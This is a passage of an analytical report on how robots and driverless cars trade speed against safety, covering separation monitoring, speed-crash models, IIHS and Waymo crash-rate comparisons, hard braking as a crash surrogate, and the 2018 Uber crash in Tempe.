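Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. If productivity means output per hour, a 60-second cycle would have shortened to about 55 seconds. Confidentiality agreements prevented the researchers from publishing the full data, and they don't report cycle times in seconds or the number of stops before and after the change. The new field still met the separation requirement, so the gain seems to have come from removing unnecessary caution, although two cells are a small sample.

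Parma and colleagues report figures that can be used to calculate cycle times. In their simulation, a robot arm repeated the same pick-and-place task for 15,000 seconds among recorded human movements. The standard controller treated the person's approach speed as constant. Two predictive controllers used the person's measured acceleration to calculate how close the arm and the person would come during an emergency stop. One mainly adjusted the arm's speed and kept it near its planned path, while the other let it swerve freely.

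| Controller | Laps completed | Average time per lap | Waypoints reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard monitoring | 41 | 366 s | 100% |
| Predictive, adjusts speed | 789 | 19.0 s | 92.9% |
| Predictive, swerves freely | 994 | 15.1 s | 62.9% |

The standard controller's frequent halts account for much of its slowness, but the comparison also reflects better prediction and the freedom to leave the path. The size of the gap is also doubtful. The published average speeds are 15% of normal for the standard controller and 81% for the speed-adjusting one. At those speeds, the speed-adjusting controller would complete about five times as many laps, not nineteen times as many.

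The swerving controller's lead disappears once missed waypoints count against it. Multiplying laps by the share of waypoints reached gives it the equivalent of 625 full laps, compared with 733 for the controller that adjusts its speed.

In a test on a real arm, the speed-adjusting controller sometimes moved the arm towards the person when the predicted separation was already below the minimum. The person had approached faster than expected, and the arm could not reverse immediately. Parma and colleagues suggest increasing the minimum distance, which would probably reduce the number of laps. They don't report how often each controller violated the minimum distance, so their results can't show whether the extra laps came with more dangerous approaches.

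### Robots in crowds

The first part of ISO 10218 excludes applications on mobile platforms and service robots that interact with the public. Researchers who study robots in crowds instead commonly report the success, collision and time-out rates together with the average navigation time of successful trials.

In a 2026 simulation by Malmir and colleagues, the halting rule lowered the robot's success rate by about 27 percentage points when ten pedestrians were in the room. Extra collisions accounted for 13.5 of those points and extra time-outs for 13.6. Collisions and time-outs need separate figures because the success rate alone doesn't distinguish between them.

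The extra collisions came from people walking into the stationary robot. Under speed and separation monitoring, a stopped robot counts as the safe outcome. Recording the robot's speed at each contact would distinguish these collisions from ones where the robot drives into someone.

### Distance, force and discomfort

Researchers can count thousands of collisions in crowd simulations because nobody gets hurt. In experiments with real people, they try to prevent contact, as Trautman did in the cafeteria by stopping his robot himself, and people also move out of the way.

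The remaining contacts are too rare to compare in a small experiment. If a robot strikes someone in one trial in 1,000, there is a 97% chance that 26 trials will include no contact. If another robot strikes people twice as often, the chance is still 95%. Researchers use distance in place of contact because they can measure it in every trial, much as road-safety researchers use near misses in place of crashes.

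The choice of distance measure can change the result. Javdani and colleagues found no significant difference between their three methods in the closest distance reached during a trial (p = 0.26). But the share of time spent within 8 cm was significantly lower with tracking (0%) than with predict-then-act (0.44%). They chose the 8 cm threshold from observations before the study, so they could not have picked it to suit the results.

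Force is useful when person and robot have to touch the same object. In *Safe Human-Robot Collaborative Transportation via Trust-Driven Role Adaptation*, Zheng, Bujarbaruah and colleagues (2022) had a person and a robot arm carry an object past obstacles that only one of them might know about. The robot predicted the force that a cooperative partner would apply and compared it with the force it measured:

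trust = 1 − min(1, difference / threshold)

When trust was low, the robot followed the person's push more closely. If trust fell below 0.5 while the object was moving quickly towards a nearby obstacle, the robot braked.

Over 100 random layouts, some with purely simulated obstacles, the share of trials that reached the target without a collision rose from 51% with an ordinary planner to 88% with this method. The average peak force that people applied fell from 63 to 54 newtons, and the time they spent pushing with more than 30 newtons fell from 5.9 to 2.3 seconds. These forces measure how hard people had to work to correct the robot, so they can indicate a conflict even when there is no collision. They differ from the impact forces that ISO 10218 limits for robots designed to touch people safely. Zheng and colleagues report no completion times, so the safer method may also have been slower.

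Questionnaires measure discomfort, which matters even when no one is injured. Javdani and colleagues asked participants to rate the robot on a seven-point scale, with questions about trust, safe distance and whether it moved too fast. The fixed robot averaged 5.6 in trials without a collision and 4.4 in trials with one. Across all three methods, collisions had a significant effect on the ratings, but the method did not. The tracking robot, which never had a collision, averaged 5.3, slightly below the other two in their collision-free trials, so participants apparently didn't rate it higher for avoiding collisions they never saw.

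## Crash records of human drivers and driverless cars

Robots that work near people collide too rarely for small experiments to compare their crash rates. Cars on public roads cover millions of miles, and official records include their crashes but seldom their travel times. The most complete evidence on both time and crashes comes from decades of research on the speeds of human drivers.

### How average speed changes the crash rate

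Researchers use two formulas to predict how crashes change when the average speed of traffic changes. The power model, which Nilsson proposed in 2004, depends on the relative change in speed:

crashes after / crashes before = (new speed / old speed)ᵏ

The exponent k is higher for more serious crashes. Woof (2020), in *Slowing down for road safety*, reports a British estimate that 1% more speed brings 3% more serious-injury crashes and 4% more fatal ones, which corresponds to exponents of about 3 and 4. The RAC Foundation (2012) reports that 5% more speed brings 10% more accidents and 20% more deaths, which fits exponents of 2 and 4.

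The exponential model, which Elvik proposed in 2013, depends on the absolute change:

crashes after / crashes before = exp(β × change in speed in km/h)

In 2019, Elvik and colleagues estimated β at 0.08 for fatal crashes, 0.06 for serious injuries and 0.04 for slight injuries, as reported in *Potential Safety Benefits Associated with Speed Limit Compliance* (Campolettano, Kusano and Victor, 2025). The table applies both models to an increase of 5 km/h, with an exponent of 4 in the power model.

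| Change in average speed | Time saved per km | Rise in fatal crashes, power model | Rise in fatal crashes, exponential model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 35 km/h | 17.1 s | 85% | 49% |
| 50 to 55 km/h | 6.5 s | 46% | 49% |
| 100 to 105 km/h | 1.7 s | 22% | 49% |

The models give similar results at around 50 km/h but differ on slower and faster roads. Elvik and colleagues found that both fit crash data well, but preferred the exponential model because it does better at high speeds. In both models, saving a second on a fast road comes with a larger percentage rise in fatal crashes than saving a second on a slow road.

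Average speed doesn't show how widely speeds vary, so Elvik extended the exponential model to cover the whole distribution. The extended model divides drivers into 12 speed groups, calculates a relative risk for each, and weights it by the group's share of traffic. Suppose there were just two groups, with half the drivers travelling at 40 km/h and half at 60. Their fatal crash rates would be 0.45 and 2.23 times the rate at 50 km/h, an average of 1.34. If everyone drove at 50 instead, fatal crashes would fall by 25%. The average time per kilometre would also fall, from 75 to 72 seconds, because the slow drivers would save more time than the fast ones lost.

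Campolettano and colleagues summarise several studies of cities that lowered their speed limits, which provide a check on the models. New York cut its default limit from 30 to 25 mph in 2014, and injuries on the affected streets fell by 39% relative to streets with unchanged limits. Even if average speed had fallen by the full 5 mph (8 km/h), the exponential model would predict only 27% fewer slight-injury crashes, so other changes probably contributed. After a similar cut in Seattle, the odds of an injury crash fell by 17% downtown and by a non-significant 7% elsewhere. In a review of 40 European cities that introduced limits of 30 km/h or 20 mph, collisions fell by an average of 23% and deaths by 37%.

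### What speeding saves and what it costs

Ellison and Greaves (2015), in *Speeding in urban environments*, compared the time drivers save by speeding with the resulting casualties. They recorded the everyday driving of 106 people over five weeks and found that speeding saved the average driver 26 seconds a day. On 100 km/h roads in dry conditions, they estimated one death for every 24,450 hours saved by the whole population and one injury for every 2,458 hours.

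At 26 seconds a day, one driver would take about 9,300 years to save 24,450 hours, the time saved per death. This is a rough estimate because the 26 seconds cover all roads. Hardly any driver could learn from experience how many deaths result from saving this time. At the monetary values used earlier to price rewards, one death is equivalent to 232,000 hours, so the time saved was worth about a tenth of the cost of the deaths alone.

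These estimates depend on which crashes and which driving the researchers include. The working-paper version of *Speeding in urban environments*, which doesn't mention dry conditions, gives one death per 18,947 hours and one injury per 1,407 hours.

People also misjudge how much time they save by driving faster. In a New Zealand project for the transport agency NZTA, drivers tended to overestimate the saving at high speeds and underestimate it at low speeds. Going from 100 to 110 km/h saves 3.3 seconds per kilometre, while going from 30 to 40 km/h saves 30 seconds.

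*Road Speed Limits*, a report by the Australian government's transport research bureau, BITRE, calculated the speed that minimises the combined cost of travel time, running the vehicle and crashes. This speed was between 90 and 100 km/h for a rural road with average crash costs, and between 110 and 120 km/h for a road with a quarter of those crash costs. By the same reasoning, a driving policy that made crashes much rarer could justify a higher speed, provided the remaining crashes did not become much more severe.

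### What carries over to a machine

A car's energy on impact depends on its mass and the square of its speed, whether a human or an automated system is driving. Going from 50 to 55 km/h raises the energy by 21%. The RAC Foundation puts a pedestrian's risk of dying at 10% when hit by a car at 30 mph and 70% at 50 mph. SWOV, the Dutch road-safety institute, recommends speed limits based on what a human body can survive: 30 km/h in built-up areas where cars mix with pedestrians and cyclists, 50 km/h where side collisions are likely, and 70 km/h on rural roads without a central barrier.

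Human reaction times don't apply to driverless cars. In the earlier stopping-distance example, reacting 0.6 seconds sooner offset the extra distance needed to stop from 50 km/h instead of 40. Higher speed still adds risk for a car that reacts faster. With the same braking as in that example, going from 50 to 55 km/h lengthens the stopping distance by 16% for a 1-second reaction and by 18% for a 0.4-second one. The percentage is larger for the faster reaction because braking makes up more of the total distance.

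Alcohol, tiredness and distraction do not carry over from human drivers to driverless cars either. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, estimates in *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* that only about a third of crashes came from mistakes that automated cars should avoid simply by seeing better and never being incapacitated. Avoiding the rest would depend on how designers programmed the cars to drive. EV Design & Manufacturing reports from the same study that planning and decision errors, such as choosing to drive too aggressively, contributed to about 40% of crashes. A policy trained to save time could repeat those errors even with perfect sensors.

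The speed models' coefficients therefore can't predict a driverless car's crash rate. They suggest that driving a given car faster raises the risk and severity of a crash, but the size of the effect has to be estimated from the car's own record.

### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

IIHS researchers compared driverless cars with human drivers in a preprint published in July 2026. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. The reports covered July 2021 to December 2024 and included many contacts too minor for a human driver to report. The researchers therefore filtered them:

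1. They combined duplicate reports and updates, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents.
2. They removed 239 incidents that happened off public roads, involved a car under manual control or were not really crashes, such as running over small debris. They also removed two with inadequate descriptions, leaving 736.
3. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the incident, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company's name on the car. They answered yes for 80 incidents and maybe for 79, and kept both groups.
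4. They selected the 64 of these 159 crashes that involved Waymo cars with no human driver, because only Waymo published the mileage needed to calculate a rate.

Waymo's cars had 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, over about 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

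Before the third step, the count for Waymo's driverless cars was 372 incidents, or 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate. That comparison would be unfair because the human figure leaves out minor bumps. Still, the conclusion depends on the researchers' judgement that 308 of the 372 incidents were too minor to count.

Waymo's rate would match the human one only if the researchers were wrong about 139 of the 308 Waymo incidents they judged too minor to count, which seems unlikely. Across all companies, police were involved in 16% of the incidents judged too minor. If 16% of Waymo's 308 belonged in the count, its rate would rise to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate. Counting only the 25 definite cases would lower Waymo's rate to 0.5.

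A policy that saved time by driving too close or too fast would probably run into the back of other vehicles more often. Waymo's car did so at a rate 91% below the human rate. It was stationary in 28 of the 64 crashes, and it was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10.

The driverless cars had 14 injury crashes in 50 million miles, a rate 81% lower than that of human drivers. Another seven crashes caused injuries of unknown severity or possibly none. If all seven were counted as injury crashes, the rate would still be about 72% below the human one.

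Waymo's driverless cars had no fatal crashes in the study period, but only about 1.1 would be expected at the human rate. A fleet with the human rate would have a one in three chance of recording none, so the absence of fatal crashes is almost no evidence that Waymo's rate is lower. The figures for cyclists are also inconclusive. Waymo had three crashes involving cyclists, a rate 19% above the human one, with an interval from 62% below the human rate to almost four times that rate.

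### Two crashes in Austin

The difference in crash rates varies widely between cities. The intervals in the table treat the human rates as exact because each rate is based on tens of thousands of crashes.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −84% to −66% |
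| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −89% to −37% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −58% to −4% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.56 million | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% | −87% to +274% |

(Teoh and colleagues put the Austin difference at 3%, while the institute's summary, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), puts it at 4%. The unrounded figures give 4%.)

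Two crashes are compatible with a true rate of 0.44 to 13.0 per million miles. Human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes over the same distance, so one fewer crash would have changed the driverless cars' rate from 4% higher than the human rate to 48% lower. The count is too small to show either that driverless cars are worse than human drivers or that they are as safe.

The Austin data are weak evidence that Waymo drove less safely there than in its other cities. At the company's overall rate of 1.28, its cars would have two or more crashes in that distance about 16% of the time. The sample was also too small to show that the cars were safer than human drivers. Even zero crashes would not have been statistically significant, because a fleet with the human crash rate would avoid crashing over that distance about 14% of the time.

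The 35% figure for San Francisco is uncertain. Its interval barely excludes equal crash rates and covers only random variation, not errors in matching Waymo's driving to comparable human driving.

### What else differs between the two groups

Driverless cars and people drive on different roads. Waymo's cars did not use freeways during the study, so Teoh and colleagues left freeways out of the human crashes and mileage too. But nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, although the human records lack a speed limit for almost a quarter of crashes. Without mileage broken down by speed limit, no one can tell how much of Waymo's advantage comes from driving on slow streets.

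The areas don't match either. Waymo's service area was roughly the city of San Francisco, while the human figures for San Francisco cover the whole urban region, including Oakland. If the city's streets are more dangerous than the region's, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage there. The mix of cities makes little difference, since weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there gives an overall reduction of 67% instead of 68%.

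Some of the human mileage figures are doubtful. The estimate for Phoenix fell from 24.3 billion miles in 2023 to 19.8 billion in 2024, while San Francisco's rose from 8.2 to 10.5 billion. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in state reporting, but found that it did not alter their conclusions.

According to IIHS, people fail to report around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes, while companies have strong legal reasons to report everything. The researchers tried to correct for this by asking what a reasonable person would report, but a reasonable person may report more crashes than people actually do. If so, the true human rate of comparable crashes is higher than 4.06, and the study understates Waymo's advantage.

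Empty cars also complicate the injury figures, because they have no passengers to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo cars, 31 were unoccupied. Six of the 31 crashes with an empty car involved a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 with people on board. Having fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it doesn't make the driving safer, and extra empty trips add traffic.

The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A crash rate below that average means that replacing average driving with Waymo's would reduce crashes, but Waymo might still drive less safely than a sober, attentive person, which is a stricter standard for judging whether a policy is reckless.

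These rates apply only to Waymo. Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that passed the same filter. Cruise was the likely or possible main contributor in 22% of them, compared with 16% for Waymo. Cruise published no comparable mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could not calculate its crash rate.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's own figures cover more than five times the distance, with 271.3 million driverless miles reported on its safety page through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

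| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's staff produced these figures, but the crash reports are public and the company provides its mileage and calculations for download. Its researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal.

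Waymo reports 21.1 million miles in Austin, about 38 times as many as in the IIHS study, with 0.52 injury crashes per million miles against a benchmark of 3.25. That rate corresponds to about 11 crashes, and the interval for the difference runs from 71% to 92% below the benchmark. The apparent disadvantage in Austin disappears in this larger sample, at least for injury crashes and by the company's own comparison.

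The size of the benefit depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crash rates tend to be higher in dense areas. Teoh and colleagues made neither adjustment. The table compares Waymo's latest injury rates with both benchmarks, although the IIHS figures cover earlier years.

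| City | Waymo's injury-crash rate | IIHS human rate | Difference | Waymo's human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.33 | −58% | 1.95 | −71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 1.73 | −50% | 2.49 | −65% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 1.27 | −47% | 6.71 | −90% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 1.42 | −63% | 3.25 | −84% |

San Francisco stands out because one human benchmark is five times the other. Correcting the IIHS figure for unreported injuries raises it only to about 1.9, so most of the gap must come from which streets and years each benchmark covers. Waymo has good reason to adjust by location, because its cars drive in the busiest parts of the city. But the "90% fewer" figure reflects that adjustment as well as the cars' record, although Waymo has the lower rate with either benchmark.

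A comparison is also misleading if it counts crashes per mile for human drivers but crashed vehicles per mile for Waymo. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A driverless fleet's figures always count its own vehicles. Waymo gives the national human rate for 2022 as 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so using the first figure makes the human rate look 42% lower than it should. Both the IIHS study and Waymo's page count crashed vehicles.

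### The missing completion times

The IIHS study and Waymo's safety page give crashes per mile but no trip durations. They can show that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but not whether their trips are faster or slower.

The nearest substitute is the speed study by Campolettano and colleagues, who work for Waymo. On two dry weekdays in September 2024, they used the sensors on Waymo's cars to measure the speed of oncoming traffic on surface streets in San Francisco and Phoenix, keeping only stretches where traffic flowed freely. They chose oncoming traffic because a Waymo car might slow down the vehicles behind it.

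Between 33% and 49% of human drivers were speeding, depending on the city and type of road. The 85th-percentile speed, which 15% of drivers exceed, was 3.6 to 7.2 mph over the limit. Waymo designs its cars to obey speed limits, so on an open street many human drivers would pull ahead of them. At 35 mph in a 30 mph zone, a driver gains 17 seconds per mile over a car at the limit. The average gain per mile over a whole trip is probably smaller, because a driver who reaches a red light sooner waits longer.

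Campolettano and colleagues then used Elvik's extended model, which is based on human data, to estimate what would happen if everyone drove at the speeds of Waymo's cars. They predicted that fatal crashes would fall by 27% to 43% and serious-injury crashes by 18% to 30%, depending on the road.

They do help answer whether Waymo's cars crash less simply because they go slower. Waymo reports a 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes, far more than the model predicts from obeying speed limits. For speed alone to explain the 81% reduction in injury crashes that IIHS found, average speed would have to fall by about 28 km/h using the coefficient for serious injuries, or 42 km/h using the one for slight injuries. On a 25 mph (40 km/h) street, that would leave the cars crawling or standing still. Most of the reduction must come from something else, such as constant attention, better prediction or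 more cautious yielding, and of these only more cautious yielding has to make trips slower.

A trip-time comparison would show how much travel time a driverless car adds for each crash it avoids. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes 20 seconds longer per mile than a human-driven car. Over a million miles, that adds about 5,600 hours. At the IIHS rates, the car avoids 2.8 crashes over that distance, or one for every 2,000 hours added. It avoids one injury crash for about every 4,500 hours added, which is more than the 2,458 hours that speeding saved for every injury in Ellison and Greaves's study. At 5 seconds per mile, the added time falls to about 1,100 hours per injury crash avoided. If the driverless car is as quick as the human driver, it avoids these crashes without adding any travel time.

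Human ride-hailing seems the obvious comparison, because passengers choose between the two services. A fair study would send cars from both services between the same addresses at the same times of day, include the wait for pickup, and record any trips that either service refused or abandoned. It would also have to separate the effect of the route from the effect of how the car drives. A driverless car that stays off freeways may take longer because of its route rather than any caution at intersections. Ten miles takes 24 minutes on city streets at an average of 25 mph, but 10 minutes for a human driver on the freeway at 60 mph.

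Even with good data on trip times, the crash data for that comparison would be incomplete. Waymo says that no public crash and mileage data exist for taxis or human ride-hailing across the range of outcomes it studies. Researchers would have to pair ride-hailing drivers' trip times with the crash rate of drivers in general, who may be safer or less safe than ride-hailing drivers.

### Changes in driving style

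Comparing one fleet before and after a change in its driving style avoids many of these problems, because the cars, the city and the reporting rules can stay the same. A company could make its cars more assertive, so that they pull out sooner or wait less at crossings, and measure how travel times and crashes change. The change in travel time should be obvious within days, but the change in crashes takes far longer to measure.

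Waymo's cars had driven 127 million fully autonomous miles through September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). An earlier edition of Waymo's safety page, apparently covering the same period, lists 0.74 injury crashes per million miles, or about 94 crashes. Subtracting these miles and crashes from Waymo's totals through June 2026 leaves about 88 crashes in 144 million miles, or 0.61 per million miles.

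The later rate is 18% lower, but the 95% interval runs from 39% lower to 10% higher. Part of the fall seems to come from easier roads, because the human benchmark also went down, from 3.97 to 3.77 for the cumulative mileage. Measured against the benchmark, the later rate is only about 9% lower, with an interval from 32% lower to 22% higher. (This treats the benchmark's fall as a change in where the cars drove, though Waymo may also have revised its human data.)

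If Waymo had made its cars more assertive at the end of September 2025, these figures would be evidence against a large increase in injury crashes, but not against one of 10% or 20%. With samples of this size, a before-and-after comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the injury-crash rate only if the increase is about 45% or more. Serious-injury crashes are too rare to compare, since Waymo's figures imply only about three in all 271 million miles.

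Detecting a 10% rise in injury crashes with the same power would take about 2.5 billion miles before the change and as many after it. Waymo's cars averaged 16 million miles a month between October 2025 and June 2026. At that pace, each period would last almost 13 years, and the cars' software would change many times.

Minor contacts are more frequent, so comparing their rates would take fewer miles. At the earlier rate of 7.4 incidents per million miles, about 220 million miles on each side would be enough to detect a 10% rise, which would take about 14 months at the same pace. But NHTSA raised its reporting threshold on 16 June 2025, so companies no longer have to report many small incidents. A comparison across that date would show a drop in reports even if the driving had not changed. More minor contacts would also not necessarily mean more injuries.

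The company could get a clearer answer by updating a random half of its cars first. Both halves would drive in the same weather, traffic and cities under the same reporting rules. The company could instead stagger the update by city, as laws on turning right at a red light were staggered, but this would be a weaker test. Random assignment doesn't reduce the mileage needed, but it removes the most obvious alternative explanations for a difference in crash rates.

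Speed profiles in driver-assistance systems are harder to assess because a person has to supervise the car and take over when necessary. People who choose a faster setting may also be those who take more risks, or they may use it mostly on empty roads. Supervisors can also prevent crashes that the faster setting would have caused, depending on how attentive they are. A difference in crash counts between settings could reflect any of these factors.

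Federal crash reports alone can't show whether faster driving profiles have higher crash rates. Companies must report certain crashes involving driver assistance or driverless cars, but no national rule requires them to report mileage. A researcher would need crashes, travel times and miles driven for each profile, with the miles broken down by type of road. A popular fast profile could have more crashes than a rarely used slow one simply because people used it for more miles.

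## Braking on public roads as evidence of risk

Measuring a modest change in a fleet's crash rate can take billions of miles of driving, but cars brake hard far more often than they crash. Road-safety researchers call such events *surrogate measures* when they use them in place of crashes. More hard braking may be an early sign that a policy saves time by taking risks, but it may also mean that the policy has become better at detecting hazards.

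### How surrogate measures work

The hand-written rule that Isele and colleagues tested in simulation used *time to collision*, which also serves as a surrogate measure:

time to collision = gap / closing speed

If a car travelling at 50 km/h is 20 m behind one travelling at 30 km/h, it closes the gap at 5.6 m/s, so the time to collision is 3.6 seconds. The calculation assumes constant speeds, so it misses tailgating, where a car may follow 5 m behind another at the same speed and, by this measure, never collide.

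*Post-encroachment time* is the time between one road user leaving the area where two paths cross and the other entering it. If a cyclist clears the area at 4.0 seconds and a car enters it at 5.2 seconds, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. It can be calculated without assuming what either would have done next, but it can miss a close call when one of them brakes. A car that makes an emergency stop just short of the cyclist and then waits may have a post-encroachment time of several seconds.

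A *hard-braking event* is a deceleration above a set threshold. In *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk*, Arora and Li (2026) use a threshold of 3 m/s², which means losing about 11 km/h in one second. A car travelling at 50 km/h exceeds this threshold if it stops in less than 32 m. In the earlier braking example, the car that began to brake 40 m from an obstacle would record no event, and the cars that began at 20 m and 15 m would record one each.

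Cars can measure their own deceleration wherever they go. The other two measures usually require cameras or sensors at fixed sites.

### Hard braking and crashes in two states

Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, tested whether roads with more hard braking also have more crashes. Most of the team works for Google. They divided roads in California and Virginia into about 166,000 segments and matched about 1.7 million police-reported crashes from a ten-year period with hard braking in September 2025 by cars using Google's Android Auto for navigation. They found that 18 times as many segments had hard braking as had crashes.

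On California's local roads, cars braked hard about once every 33 miles and had 7.5 crashes per million miles, or roughly 4,000 hard-braking events per crash. On its freeways, there were about 600 per crash. Per mile, freeways had a tenth of the hard braking of local roads but two thirds of the crashes. A fleet that moved much of its driving to freeways would therefore brake hard far less often, but its crash rate would not fall as much.

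The main analysis adjusted for traffic volume, segment length, road type, number of lanes, ramps and bends. Segments with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, and chance is very unlikely to explain either result. The association was much stronger in Virginia. If the published coefficients use natural logarithms, doubling the rate of hard braking was associated with 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. The California result is statistically significant because 100,000 segments are enough to detect even a tiny association.

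Arora and Li describe a freeway merge in the San Francisco Bay Area that had 70 times the average rate of hard braking for a California freeway and a crash about every six weeks for ten years. Hard braking clearly identified a dangerous place. By the California coefficient, however, 70 times as much hard braking would be associated with only 9% more crashes, while the presence of a ramp was associated with about 3.5 times as many.

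Most of the crashes also happened years before the braking. The study shows that roads with a history of crashes have more hard braking now, which is a weaker finding than that hard braking predicts future crashes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the findings to factors that change slowly, such as road layout and local driving habits.

The location of hard braking also matters. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a comparison of hard braking with 4.5 years of rear-end crashes at eight intersections with traffic lights. Hard braking more than 400 feet (122 m) before the stop line was strongly associated with these crashes, though eight intersections are a small sample. Drivers who brake hard that far back are probably reacting to an unexpected queue, whereas those who brake hard near the line may only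 be responding to a changing light.

The main limitation of these studies for judging a driving policy is that they compare places. Arora and Li caution that their results don't support conclusions about how risky a way of driving is, independent of location.

### When the driver is a machine

Li and colleagues cite two conditions for a valid surrogate: it should have similar causes to crashes, and it should rise and fall with them. Hard braking by people plausibly meets the first condition, since a driver who notices a hazard late may brake hard or crash. A machine, however, may brake late because its designers rely on its fast reactions, as in the late-braking strategy modelled earlier.

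The difference shows up when the crash rate is split into parts:

crash rate = hard-braking events per mile × share that end in a crash + crashes without hard braking

Suppose a driverless car brakes hard three times as often as a person, but each of those events is a tenth as likely to end in a crash. Its rate of crashes after hard braking is then 70% lower than the person's. A software update can change how likely a hard-braking event is to end in a crash.

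The last term in the formula covers crashes in which the car brakes too late or not at all. A count of hard-braking events does not include these crashes.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was behind the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

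| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | About 45 mph | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | The software classifies her as a bicycle, but not on the car's path |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | The software sees an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it |
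| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Steering around her is no longer possible, and the software recognises an emergency |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | The software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. It was also not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

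Once it recognised an emergency, the software followed these rules:

1. A situation counted as an emergency if preventing a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³ (the *jerk* limit).
2. The software then withheld braking for one second, which Uber called *action suppression*. During that second it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. It gave the operator no alert.
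3. If braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked as hard as they allowed.
4. If it could not, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It did not brake hard merely to soften an impact.

Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms would otherwise have made the car brake or swerve violently.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the delay raised the impact speed. The car was about 22 m from the woman when the software recognised the emergency. Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of 8.4 m/s², which is above the software's limit but below the 9.0 m/s² that police calculated the car could achieve there. If the car had immediately braked as hard as the software's limits allowed, it would have hit her at about 30 mph instead of 39. Much of that remaining speed is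 due to the jerk limit, which meant the car needed more than a second to reach full braking. With the 20 m/s³ jerk limit that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph.

Needless braking can also cause crashes. If 999 of every 1,000 alarms were false, and one in a hundred needless hard stops led to a rear-end collision, braking at every alarm would cause about ten such collisions for each real emergency. The NTSB does not say how many of Uber's alarms were false. It reports that Uber's self-driving test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents since September 2016, and that in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. It is not clear from the report how many of those 25 followed a sudden stop.

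Action suppression could not distinguish false alarms from real ones, so it delayed braking for both. This removed some needless caution but increased the risk in a real emergency. It also depended on an attentive operator. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one in autumn 2017. On this trip, the operator was looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads, and her phone was streaming a television show.

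The car also had Volvo's emergency braking system, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. These are the manufacturer's own simulations, but they suggest that a car already on sale could have avoided the collision or reduced its speed.

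After the crash, Uber removed action suppression and allowed hard braking to soften an impact. It reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence about what the change would have done at 45 mph in Tempe.

### Stopping for no good reason

*Phantom braking*, a sudden stop for a hazard that does not exist, endangers people inside the car and behind it. NHTSA opened an investigation of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, in May 2024. According to The Washington Times (2024), the agency had received two reports of motorcycles running into the back of Zoox cars that braked suddenly. According to 凤凰网's *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026), a Chinese news report, the riders were injured, Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 to correct their braking, and NHTSA later closed the case after concluding that a software update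 had solved the problem.

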